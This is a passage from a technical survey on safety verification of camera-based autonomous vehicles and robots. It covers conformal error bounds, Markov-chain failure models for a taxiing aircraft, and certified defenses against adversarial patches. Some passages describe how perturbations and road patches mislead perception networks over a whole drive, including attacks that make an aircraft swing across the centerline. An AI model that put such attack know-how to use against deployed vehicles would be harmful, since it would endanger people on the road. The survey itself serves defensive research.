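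A single limit for the whole run must cover the error at the worst moment, so it is looser than necessary the rest of the time. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reduces this looseness by dividing the state space into M regions and calculating a limit for each. A run's score in a region is its largest error while the vehicle is there. If each regional limit fails with probability at most α/M, then by the union bound the probability that any of them fails during the run is at most α.

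The sum is now over regions instead of frames, which greatly reduces the number of calibration runs needed. The test case is the MountainCar hill climb, with 90 steps per run. With seven regions and α = 5%, each limit has to hold in 99.3% of runs, which requires at least 139 calibration runs. A separate limit for each of the 90 steps would have to hold in 99.94% of runs, which would require at least 1,799. Only 1,500 runs were available for calibration, so the per-step method would have given no finite limit.

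A reachability tool then computes the reachable sets, allowing any error up to the limit for the region. The car can leave these sets only if an error exceeds its limit, so the sets contain the whole run with probability at least 95%.

A genetic algorithm chooses the regions by trying many divisions, combining the good ones and changing them at random. It favors divisions that give small limits in regions the car visits often, and it gives early steps more weight because early uncertainty has more time to grow. The algorithm uses 500 runs separate from those that later determine the limits. Otherwise, it could pick regions where those later runs happened to have small errors, and the 95% guarantee would no longer hold.

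In MountainCar, a convolutional network estimates the car's position from a 400 by 600 pixel greyscale image, while the controller receives the true speed. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment later in the year. It compared the regions with an earlier method that also covers whole runs but lets the limit depend on time instead of state. That method needs some runs to decide how the limit should vary over time. The table gives the width of the computed sets on a track 1.8 units long.

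| Limits | Widest set | Sum of widths over 90 steps | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 0.456 | 9.85 | 116 h |
| 3 regions | 0.203 | 6.07 | 100 h |
| 4 regions | 0.168 | 5.27 | 107 h |
| 7 regions | 0.115 | 4.36 | 256 h |
| Time-based, 100 runs for tuning | 0.225 | 6.61 | 49 h |
| Time-based, 200 runs for tuning | 0.177 | 5.51 | 48 h |

Waite and colleagues compared their result of 0.115 with the 0.225 in the fifth row, a reduction of 49%. The widest set is 35% smaller than in the better-tuned version in the last row, and the sum of widths is 21% smaller. The computation takes five times as long, because a set that overlaps two regions splits into two branches that the tool must follow separately. Geng and colleagues also let the failure probability differ between regions, but with seven regions this made almost no difference.

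The test case also favours error limits that depend on state, because Waite and colleagues blurred every image in the same way. The image, and therefore the error, depends only on the car's position, which is not true on a runway.

In Geng and colleagues' second test case, a one-tenth-scale racing car takes a corner using a laser scanner instead of a camera. The computed sets covered 2.456 m² in total with nine regions and 2.469 m² with the best time-based limits, a difference of 0.5%. The proved distance from the wall was 21 cm with the regions and 20 cm with the time-based limits. Most of the branching came from the controller, which always steers fully left or fully right, so they merged similar branches to limit the number. With at most 100 branches per step, the computation took 109 hours. Lowering the limit to 25 cut the time to 49 hours but reduced the proved distance from the wall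 to 9 cm.

Waite and colleagues argue that purely statistical sets are too large because they don't use the equations of motion. I find this unconvincing for a single controller, because their method already requires runs with that controller and known true states, and scoring the lateral deviation in those runs directly would often give a tighter limit. Bounding perception error first would be more useful if the same limits could be reused for a new controller, but Waite and colleagues leave that case to future work.

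### A Markov chain for the taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway, without bounding the errors. They study a 24-layer network developed by Boeing, which is much larger than the one in the taxiing proof. Their data are 11,108 images with known positions.

They divide the taxiway, which extends 8 m to each side, into five bands, and the heading into three ranges: roughly straight (up to 11.7° either way), left and right. Then they count how often the network places an image in each band. The controller treats the two left bands alike and the two right bands alike, so the table below combines each pair.

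| True position | Read as center | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left (4.8 to 8 m) | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% |
| Left (1.6 to 4.8 m) | 62.6% | 37.2% | 0.1% |
| Center | 84.2% | 1.0% | 14.8% |
| Right (1.6 to 4.8 m) | 33.9% | 0.1% | 66.0% |
| Far right (4.8 to 8 m) | 24.0% | 0% | 76.0% |

A similar table for the heading shows that the network reads a straight aircraft as pointing left 30.4% of the time.

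These tables define a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. In each step, the model draws an estimated position and an estimated heading from the tables. The controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to the next state. The run fails if the aircraft leaves the taxiway or its heading differs from the taxiway's direction by more than 35°.

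The most likely path off the taxiway has three steps. An aircraft in the center and pointing straight turns right by mistake with probability 26.6%, mostly because the network misclassifies its heading as left. This takes it into the right band, pointing right. There it fails to turn back and continues into the far right band with probability 19.9%. From there it leaves the taxiway with probability 17.2%. The probability of all three steps is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091, or 0.9%.

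A *run-time check* is meant to catch bad readings before the controller uses them. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 5,554 other images to find patterns of neuron activity that occur when the network is wrong by more than 1 m or 5°. If an image produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. On these, the network chose the right band 65.8% of the time, up from 62.4% without the check, and the right heading range 76.0% of the time, up from 70.0%.

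The model checker PRISM computes the failure probabilities for any number of steps in a fraction of a second. Păsăreanu and colleagues show only curves, but their tables and transition rules give the following values for an aircraft that starts centered and pointing straight.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Off the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Off the taxiway within 29 moves | 21% | 14% |
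| Turned more than 35° within 29 moves | about 25% | about 13% |

When the aircraft leaves the taxiway, it almost always does so on the right. Chakraborty and Bansal, using a different network, also found more failures on that side in their simulator search.

These probabilities are not realistic for an actual aircraft, because a single wrong turn in the model changes the heading by a whole range and the position by a whole 3.2 m band, while a real steering system reacts to a small misreading with a small correction. The comparison between the two columns is more informative. The check removes a third of the exits even though it improves the network's accuracy by only a few percentage points, because leaving the taxiway takes several mistakes in a row.

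The probabilities estimated from these counts are also uncertain. None of the 398 images from the far left was read as right, so the chain gives this mistake a probability of zero, but its true probability could be as high as 0.75%. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals for the failure probabilities with another tool, FACT, which finished only the three-move version within the two-hour time limit.

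### Bright and dark runways

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, separated the 11,108 images into bright and dark conditions and found that the network classifies the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. In the dark images, it classifies an aircraft in the center as pointing left (621 images) more often than straight (499).

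Each condition has its own Markov chain, and 20 steps in one condition make up a *scenario*. For each scenario, the aircraft's probability of failing from each starting state is calculated once, along with where it is likely to be at the end if it has not failed. Longer sequences then need only matrix multiplication. The table gives the highest failure probability over two scenarios when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting in the center and pointing straight.

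| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled version uses a single table for all images, which implies that the light changes at random from one frame to the next, in proportion to the number of images of each kind. The accuracy figures suggest that about 57% of the images are dark. If 57% of runs were dark throughout and the rest bright throughout, about 33% of them would fail, which is close to the pooled figure. But nearly all the risk comes from the dark runs, so the pooled figure would overstate the risk tenfold for an operator who taxied only in bright light and understate it by almost half for one who taxied only in the dark.

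Watson and colleagues also derive a rule for an unknown number of scenarios. It requires a condition on where the aircraft is likely to be at the start of a scenario. The condition has to keep the failure probability in that scenario to at most ε, and it has to hold again at the end if the aircraft has not failed. If both are true, the probability of failing in k scenarios is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

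For bright scenarios, they found such a condition with ε = 1%, which gives a limit of 9.6% after ten scenarios, or 200 steps. If bright and dark scenarios can follow each other in any order, the smallest ε they report is 30.6%, and the limit after ten scenarios is 97%. Grouping frames into scenarios slows the growth of the failure probability but doesn't stop it. Only a scenario with no chance of failure avoids this growth, and Watson and colleagues found one for a simulated racing car on straight track.

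### When frames share their errors

Two frames taken a second apart show the same light and often the same markings, so if the network misreads the first, it is more likely to misread the second.

Limits for whole runs allow for dependence between frames, as explained above, but the Markov chain does not. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that each image is an independent draw from the images possible at that position. They also draw the position and heading estimates independently, although glare would probably spoil both at once. Treating images as independent makes the results too optimistic, most of all for the run-time check. If 17.9% of images fail the check and the failures are independent, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But the camera takes successive pictures from nearly the same place, so if glare makes one image fail, the next nine will probably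 fail too, and the system will abort far more often than the model predicts.

Watson and colleagues remove part of the problem by keeping the lighting constant for 20 steps and counting position and heading jointly in their tables. But they still treat the images within a scenario as independent, so a tyre mark that causes the network to err for five frames counts as five unrelated errors.

Error rates can also depend on where the aircraft is within a band. A table gives one error rate for the whole band from 1.6 to 4.8 m, but the network may misread 10% of images at its inner edge and 50% at its outer edge. An aircraft drifting outward spends its time where the rate is highest, so the average of 30% understates its risk. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving each transition a range of probabilities instead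 of a single number. The range accounts for both the limited data and the variation within a band, which is estimated by logistic regression. The model checker then uses the worst values in each range. The method was tested on automatic braking, not steering, with the object detector YOLO11 in CARLA. It gave cautious safety estimates, while simpler models sometimes overestimated the car's safety.

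### When the calibration data no longer fit

All these probabilities apply only to conditions like those in the data. Waite and colleagues trained their network on images with varying contrast and tested it on blurred ones. The limits remained valid, but only because the calibration runs had the same blur. Such a change therefore requires new calibration data but not new training data. Waite and colleagues leave the step from simulation to a real vehicle to future work, while Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images does not change over time.

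Even with matching data, the guarantee holds only on average across conditions. Suppose 3% of the calibration runs take place at dusk and the network fails in all of them. A 95% limit can still be correct, because the dusk runs fall within the permitted 5%, but it gives no protection when taxiing at dusk. Separate limits for each condition would solve this, but each would need its own calibration runs.

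Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measure whether a model still fits when the environment changes. Like Cleaveland and colleagues, they first build a Markov model with ranges of transition probabilities, then calculate a lower bound, 1 − β, on the probability that a run is safe. Next, they collect runs in the new environment and use Bayesian statistics to estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that the environment's true transition probabilities lie within the model's ranges. The final guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, a run in the new environment is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β. Wider ranges raise the confidence but lower the bound on safety. In tests on a simple navigation task and MountainCar, the confidence reliably separated familiar environments from changed ones. An operator still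 needs runs from the new environment before relying on the result.

An attacker can invalidate the assumptions about both dependence and calibration. A printed road patch causes errors that occur together and in the same direction. It also makes the new run different from every calibration run, and the attacker can choose the pattern after the engineers have published their limits. None of the papers in this section covers this case. A run-time check based on the network's ordinary mistakes does not rule out such an attack, since an attacker who knows the check can search for a pattern that passes it.

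The taxiing experiments suggest that chosen errors can do more harm than random errors of similar size. If the pixel values in the test by Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues run from 0 to 255, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, which equals the largest pixel change in the attack by Julian and colleagues. That attack took the aircraft off the taxiway, while 90% of the runs with random noise ended within 1.9 m of the centerline. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different steering laws. Adding attacked runs to the calibration data would cover only the patches in those runs, so a defense against every patch of a given size needs more than calibration, even if it includes a conformal step.

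## Certificates against adversarial patches over a whole drive

An adversarial patch is a sticker or painted area with a pattern designed to mislead a neural network. Certified defenses against patches assume that an attacker can change only a limited area of the image, but can set the pixels there to any values. Nearly all of these certificates apply to single images, and most concern labels rather than distances or angles.

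### What agreement across masks proves

Most of these defenses cover part of the image with a mask, an area of fixed pixel values. If the mask hides the whole patch, the network receives the same input as it would without the attack. Because the patch's location is unknown, the defense uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one is sure to hide it. Suppose the image is 512 pixels wide, the patch is at most 60 pixels wide, and each mask covers a vertical strip 100 pixels wide. If a new mask starts every 100 − 60 + 1 = 41 pixels, every possible patch lies entirely inside at least one mask, and twelve masks are enough for the whole image.

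The network's outputs under the twelve masks may differ, and the defense has no way to identify which output is unaffected by the patch. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) solves this with a second round of masks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes PatchCleanser's certification procedure, which requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks.

Suppose an image meets this condition and an attacker then adds a patch. If the first mask hides the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the label is correct whatever second mask the defense adds. A different first mask may leave the patch visible and give a wrong label. But one of the second masks then hides the patch and restores the correct label, so the wrong label does not hold under every second mask and the defense rejects that first mask.

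This certificate applies to a clean image, but a car's camera may only ever record the patched one. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that the usual check can't certify an image if a patch has already changed its label. The check requires the outputs for the masked images to match the output for the unmasked one, but the output changes when a mask covers the patch. The *MRCert* method adds further masks, up to four at once. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, its certified accuracy is 35.1% for attacked images with patches of 16 pixels, where the best earlier method fails completely.

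A weaker guarantee is available at run time without extra masks. If the network gives the same answer when one first mask is combined with every second mask, that answer is also its output for some doubly masked image in which the patch is not visible. This does not prove that the answer is right, because the two masks may cover parts of the image that the network needs.

That problem can be serious for traffic signs, because a mask large enough to cover a patch can also hide the digits of a speed limit. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of sign images for the two networks. Training the networks on images with pairs of the defense's own masks raised this to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

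Lane lines are long, so a small mask leaves most of them visible. But the road patches that Sato and Chen tested measure 3.6 by 36 m and start 7 m ahead of the car. For a camera 1.2 m above the road with a 60° field of view, such a patch spans 45% of the image's width. A mask that covers it hides the whole lane from 7 m to 43 m ahead.

### From certified pixels to metres and degrees

Many lane detectors use segmentation, which labels every pixel as lane line or background. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) certify such labels pixel by pixel in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. Their method masks parts of the image in several copies. It has to label the masked pixels too, so a second network fills them in with a plausible reconstruction before the segmentation network labels each copy.

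One of the method's two kinds of guarantee is *certified recovery*, which means the defense outputs the same label with or without the patch. The defense divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked images, each showing only every fifth column. A patch touches at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five images. If the predictions from all five agree on a pixel's label, the patch can change at most two of them, so the majority label stays the same.

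*Certified detection* allows the patch to change a label but guarantees an alert if it does. Here each mask hides only one strip, and the defense compares the normal output with the output under every mask. A pixel counts as certified if its label is the same in all of these outputs. The table shows results for the BEiT-B network on the ADE20K collection of everyday scenes.

| | Detection | Recovery |
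|---|---|---|
| Patch size, share of image | 1% | 0.5% |
| Pixels certified and correct | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| Certified recall, large classes such as road | 57.3% | 41.3% |
| Certified recall, all classes | 32.6% | 13.0% |
| Overlap with correct regions, no attack | 53.1% | 24.9% |
| False alerts on correctly labelled pixels | 20.0% | none possible |

Certified recall is the share of a class's true area that keeps its correct label under any patch. It is much lower for the average class than for large ones, because a patch can cover most or all of a small object. Even without an attack, recovery also halves output quality, because each masked image hides four fifths of the scene.

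Neither guarantee limits false positives. A pixel without a certificate might receive any label, and Yatsura and colleagues could not derive a useful upper limit on how many pixels a patch can add to a class. For steering, limiting false positives is as important as recall, because an attacker who can't erase the real lane line may be able to make the model detect a false one beside it.

To bound the steering, we need the range in which the detected line can lie. Suppose a defense could prove that a patch moves the line by at most 10 pixels in each of two image rows. With a focal length of 900 pixels, this is 10 × 10/900 = 0.11 m in the row that shows the road 10 m ahead, and 0.33 m in the row for 30 m. The line's direction can be off by up to (0.11 + 0.33)/20 = 0.022 radians, or 1.3°. At the car, the extended line can be off by up to 0.33 m.

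Under the steering law of the small electric car in the section on perception contracts, these two errors can cause a lateral deviation of up to 0.33 + 0.022/0.161 = 0.47 m. This figure leaves out the error the network makes without a patch, which adds to both of them. A real lane detector also fits a curve through many points, and the proof would have to cover this calculation.

Computing time is another obstacle. Certified recovery took 1.2 hours for 2,000 images on five graphics processors, or about two seconds per image. A camera that delivers 20 frames per second leaves 0.05 seconds per frame.

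### Certified friction and robust steering

In *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) say they are the first to combine a certified prediction with a robust controller. Their vehicle follows a lane. The controller already knows the vehicle's lateral position and heading, and the network uses the camera image only to estimate how well the tyres grip the road. The measure of grip is *cornering stiffness*, the sideways force per radian of tyre slip. It ranges from 20,000 N/rad on snow to 120,000 N/rad on dry asphalt.

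Their certificate uses random noise instead of masks. The system adds different noise to the image many times, runs the network on each version and takes the median estimate. Suppose an attacker changes the image by at most ε, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. If the noise has standard deviation v, the new median lies between two percentiles of the estimates for the original image:

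lower percentile = Φ(−ε/v), upper percentile = Φ(ε/v)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = v, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The theorem assumes that the median for the clean image is within β of the true stiffness. It then extends the interval between the percentiles, where necessary, to reach β below and above the clean median. A controller that is robust for every stiffness in this interval remains robust under any attack up to ε. A larger ε gives a wider interval, so the controller has to drive more slowly and may have to stop.

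The theorem calculates the interval from the clean image, which an attacked car doesn't have. But the same percentile rule also works in reverse, so the percentiles for the attacked image enclose the clean median. Widening them by β on both sides gives an interval that is sure to contain the true stiffness.

"Robust" here means that the vehicle's distance from its ideal path never exceeds some constant, and that the vehicle converges to a reference path. The theorem shows that such a constant exists, but not that it is less than the 0.735 m between the car and the lane line.

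Yang and colleagues tested the system on images from CARLA and two sets of real driving images. An attack that made the road seem less slippery raised their measure of instability from 0 to 200 on all three. With median smoothing, the measure stayed at 0, and the speed was within about 1% of its value without an attack.

A second version classifies the weather or road surface and looks up the stiffness. Predicting snow on a sunny day counts as safe, because it only slows the car down. Smoothing reduced the instability under attack from 200 to 6.4 in CARLA, and from 37.5 to 19.0 and 61.5 to 6.8 on the real images. (Two of the result tables have their headings swapped. The column labelled "Velocity" in the stability test contains instability, and the one labelled "Instability" in the speed test contains speeds.)

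These certificates do not cover patches. The largest certified change in the paper is 2.26. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all three colour values of one pixel by 0.5 is a change of 0.87, so a patch of seven such pixels exceeds the limit.

### A certificate for a whole robot run

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends masking to a sequence of actions by a robot arm. The arm is controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each query, the model returns a short series of movements, and the robot carries out some of them before the next query. The attacker may repaint one region of limited size in each camera view, and the region may move between queries.

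Exact agreement between masks is too much to ask of continuous movements, so the defense needs a tolerance. Lu and colleagues calibrate it on runs without an attack, in two stages. For every pair of masks i and j, they first measure how much adding mask j changes the action predicted under mask i alone. The 95th percentile of these changes, Q_ij, serves as the normal scale for that pair. Dividing each change by its normal scale gives a score z_ij. Each run then receives a single score:

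S = max over queries of ( min over first masks i of ( max over second masks j of z_ij ) )

This is the smallest tolerance at which every query in the run has at least one first mask that passes all its checks. The conformal formula from the previous section gives the general tolerance τ from the scores of a separate set of clean runs. Lu and colleagues set the permitted failure rate to 50%, so the formula guarantees only that half of clean runs will pass. A lower failure rate would let more runs pass but require a looser tolerance, which weakens the certificate.

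During operation, the defense searches for a first mask i such that adding any second mask j changes the predicted action by at most τ·Q_ij. If it finds one, the robot carries out the action predicted under mask i alone, and the query counts as certified. One of the second masks must have covered the patch, so this action is within the tolerance of a prediction the attacker could not influence. If no mask passes, the robot carries out the best candidate without a certificate.

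A run is certified if every query in it is certified. This does not guarantee that the robot completes its task, because small permitted differences could add up and predictions from doubly masked images could be wrong. Lu and colleagues therefore add the condition that a run must succeed whenever each of its actions stays within the tolerance of some patch-free, doubly masked prediction. Under this condition, a certified run is sure to succeed, but the condition assumes most of what one would want to prove. They support the condition by testing the models under random masks.

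The table gives average results for four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving objects. "Defended" is the share of attacked runs in which the robot succeeded, and "certified" is the share in which it succeeded and every query passed. The texture attack changes the surface of an object instead of adding a patch.

| Model | Patch, defended | Patch, certified | Texture, defended | Texture, certified |
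|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned with masks | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

Based on the calibration, only about half of new clean runs should pass at this setting, but the certified rates are higher. This may be because the defended robot acts on masked images and so passes through different states than in the calibration runs.

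On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch and four of ten with one. The defense raised the number of successes with a patch to six, of which three were certified. With so few trials, the true certified rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

### Certifying one run or all runs

Lu and colleagues' method can certify a run only after it has ended. If the fortieth query fails, the robot has already acted on an uncertified prediction. For a car, a certificate covering the first two seconds is of little use if the car leaves its lane in the third.

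The 94% for OpenVLA-OFT was also measured only under the patches that Lu and colleagues tried. A different patch may make more queries fail the check, although it can't make a certified query return an action outside the tolerance. In image classification, by contrast, a certified accuracy of 60% holds for every patch of the given size, because it is computed from the clean images alone. A safety proof made in advance has to show that, for every state the vehicle can reach, the check will pass and the resulting action is safe.

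Lane keeping has an advantage here over moving objects, because an invariant set can replace the condition about task success. The action is a steering angle, so the tolerance has a definite effect on the vehicle's path. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's steering may differ by 0.5° from a patch-free prediction, and the estimates from doubly masked images are always within 0.5 m and 1° of the truth. By the earlier formula for a steering gap, the aircraft stays within

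1.009 × (0.5 + 0.595 × 1 + 0.5/0.74) = 1.79 m

of the centerline. The designer would have to prove the limits of 0.5 m and 1° for images with two masks, which is harder than for complete images.

The check would also have to run much faster. With an 8-by-8 grid of masks, one of the settings in *CertVLA*, each query takes at least 66 runs of the network, and up to 4,161 if most first masks fail late.

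### How many uncertified frames a car can survive

If a frame has no certificate, the estimate could be anything. In the worst case, the car steers as hard as it can in the wrong direction. Assume that the car's lateral acceleration is limited to a = 3 m/s² and that it starts in the center of its lane, parallel to the lines. After T seconds of full wrong steering, it has moved ½aT² sideways and has a sideways speed of aT. Even if the camera then works perfectly and the car steers back at full strength, cancelling that speed takes another T seconds and another ½aT². The greatest deviation is therefore

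½aT² + ½aT² = aT²

For this to stay within 0.735 m, T must be below √(0.735/3) = 0.495 seconds. At 20 frames per second, the car can tolerate nine wrong frames in a row, but a tenth takes it just over the line.

| Wrong frames in a row | Duration | Deviation when they end | Greatest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 s | 0.09 m | 0.19 m |
| 9 | 0.45 s | 0.30 m | 0.61 m |
| 10 | 0.50 s | 0.38 m | 0.75 m |
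| 14 | 0.70 s | 0.74 m | 1.47 m |
| 20 | 1.00 s | 1.50 m | 3.00 m |

The limit is lower if the car is off-center. A car that is 0.42 m off-center and moving parallel to the lane has 0.315 m of margin left and can tolerate six wrong frames.

The calculation assumes that the steering reaches full strength at once, but real cars limit how quickly the steering angle can change. Other software may also intervene. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), patches changed the target direction produced by a simulated driving system's network, but in two locations the steering commands hardly changed because GPS-based rules determined them. A proof can use such limits if they are part of the system, but it can't assume them for a system that steers by camera alone.

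A patch on the road stays in view for many frames, so certificate failures in those frames may not be independent. At 29 m/s, a small sticker visible from 40 m away until it is 5 m ahead appears in about 24 consecutive frames, and a patch 36 m long appears in about 49. If the sticker defeats the certificate because it lies beside a worn lane line, for example, it may do so in most of these frames. If 5% of frames had no certificate and failures were independent, the chance that ten given frames all fail would be about 1 in 10 trillion, but with a patch in view it could be much higher.

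The check flags each frame that fails, so the car could ignore those frames and steer by its last certified estimate. Suppose that estimate was within 0.1 m and 0.5° of the truth, a gyroscope measures all later turning exactly, and the car follows the expected curve of the road. If the road's true curvature differs from the expected curvature by at most 1/2,000 per metre, the car can drive this way for about 1.1 seconds, or 22 frames, and still recover before it touches the line. This is more than twice as long as under full wrong steering, but not quite long enough to pass the sticker.

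### What the worst sequence looks like

The taxiing attacks in Julian and colleagues' stress test changed every pixel slightly instead of using a patch. The search simulated where each push left or right would take the aircraft and gradually focused on the more promising sequences of pushes.

The most harmful change to a single frame was not always the most harmful over the whole run. With pixel changes of up to 0.035, the search took the aircraft off the taxiway by turning it first right and then sharply left, while pushing it in the same direction every time did not. When the search could also choose weaker changes, it found a longer sequence in which the aircraft swung back and forth across the centerline, further each time. Random changes of the same maximum size never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the center, even when the program picked the most harmful of 5,000 at every step.

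Julian and colleagues repeated one successful attack from different points along the taxiway, and the aircraft reached the edge only in runs where it crossed the centerline in a gap between two dashes. A proof whose state includes only crosstrack position and heading has to assume the worst position along the taxiway in every frame. The distance to a patch fixed to the road is similarly important, and a proof can include it in the state.

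### Bounding the estimate while the vehicle moves

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) comes closest to joining a certificate for each frame to a guarantee for the whole run. It uses the taxiing aircraft and the network that Katz and colleagues verified. In every frame, a verifier computes the range of estimates the network could have produced from the original image, assuming an attacker changed each pixel by at most a given amount. The system widens this range by e, a limit on the network's ordinary error, to get a set that contains the aircraft's true state, even though the system only has the attacked image.

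A safety filter then checks the planned steering command. Before the drive, a calculation like Chakraborty and Bansal's gives every state x a value V(x), which is at least zero if some sequence of commands can keep the aircraft on the runway. If the planned command leads to V ≥ 0 from every state in the set, the aircraft carries it out. Otherwise, the filter picks the command whose lowest resulting V over the set is highest. Under this filter, the states with V ≥ 0 form an invariant set.

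For this result, Rober and colleagues assume that the limit e always holds and that, when the filter intervenes, the same steering direction is safe for all possible states near the boundary. The second assumption is reasonable on a runway 20 m wide, where the set of possible states usually touches only one edge. In a highway lane, a position uncertain by 0.8 m either way could put the car on either line, and no steering direction would be safe in both cases.

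An attack that changed pixels by up to 0.021 took the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, although the set of possible states extended past the edge for about 3 m of taxiing. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the images, all of which stayed on the runway. Each step took 0.032 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

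The verifier's range covers small changes to the whole image, so it doesn't cover a patch with arbitrary pixel values. A masking defense could supply a different range, and the filter would work the same way.

### A proof that covers every patch in advance

The existing parts fit together into a proof for every run, at least on paper. It would have five steps:

1. The designer divides the vehicle's positions and headings into cells, as Katz and colleagues did. For each cell, a camera surrogate generates all the images that the camera could take without a patch. With Akinwande and colleagues' surrogate, the designer could specify the range of sun heights.
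2. The designer fixes the largest patch to be covered and calculates where it can appear in the image if it lies on the road. A sticker 0.5 m wide takes up 9% of the image's width at 5 m and 1% at 40 m, for a camera with a 60° field of view. The masks have to cover every such region.
3. A network verifier proves that the estimate is within r of the true value for every generated image under every pair of masks. Here r stands for two limits, one in metres and one in degrees.
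4. During the drive, the defense accepts the estimate under a single mask if no second mask changes it by more than 2r.
5. A reachability calculation allows an error of 3r in every frame and searches for an invariant set inside the lane.

With a tolerance of 2r, no frame can fail the check. One of the masks hides the patch, so the attacker cannot influence any estimate that includes this mask. Each of these estimates is within r of the truth, so they differ from one another by at most 2r, and the mask passes. The defense may accept a different mask that leaves the patch partly visible. But that mask also passed the check, so its estimate is within 2r of the estimate made with the covering mask added, which is within r of the truth. The total error is therefore at most 3r.

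This removes the problem of uncertified frames, as long as the vehicle stays where step 3 holds. It also means the camera surrogate never has to draw a patch, which it can't do reliably. It only has to match the real image outside the masks, and any remaining difference widens the error limit as described in the section on camera models.

Suppose the verifier proves limits of 0.1 m and 1° for the small electric car in the section on perception contracts. The accepted estimates are then within 0.3 m and 3° of the truth, and a car that starts near the center stays within

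0.3 + tan(3°)/0.161 = 0.63 m

The taxiing aircraft has much more room. With limits of 0.3 m and 0.5° for the masked images, it would stay within 1.009 × (0.9 + 0.595 × 1.5) = 1.81 m of the centerline.

The aircraft would therefore be the natural first test. Twelve masks, used singly and in pairs, give 78 images to verify for each cell. If each image takes as long as Cai and colleagues' one-step analysis, the complete grid would need about 4,000 machine-hours, roughly as many as their two-step unrolling took. The image processing would also have to change, because its final brightness adjustment lets a patch in one corner alter all 128 numbers. The defense would have to repeat this adjustment using only the unmasked part of the image.

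The proof would cover one patch at a time. For two separate stickers, the defense would need two masks to hide them and two more for the check, so the network would have to steer with four parts of the image missing.

No published work appears to have completed such a proof, either for a car in its lane or for the taxiing aircraft. For cars, step 3 is the hardest. Lane detectors such as LaneNet are far larger than any network in the closed-loop proofs so far, and they have to remain accurate to about 10 cm with two parts of the image hidden. They can't do this against a patch as wide as the lane, because the masks would hide the lane lines along most of the visible road. The car would then need another source of information, such as a map, a second sensor or a record of the road from recent camera images.
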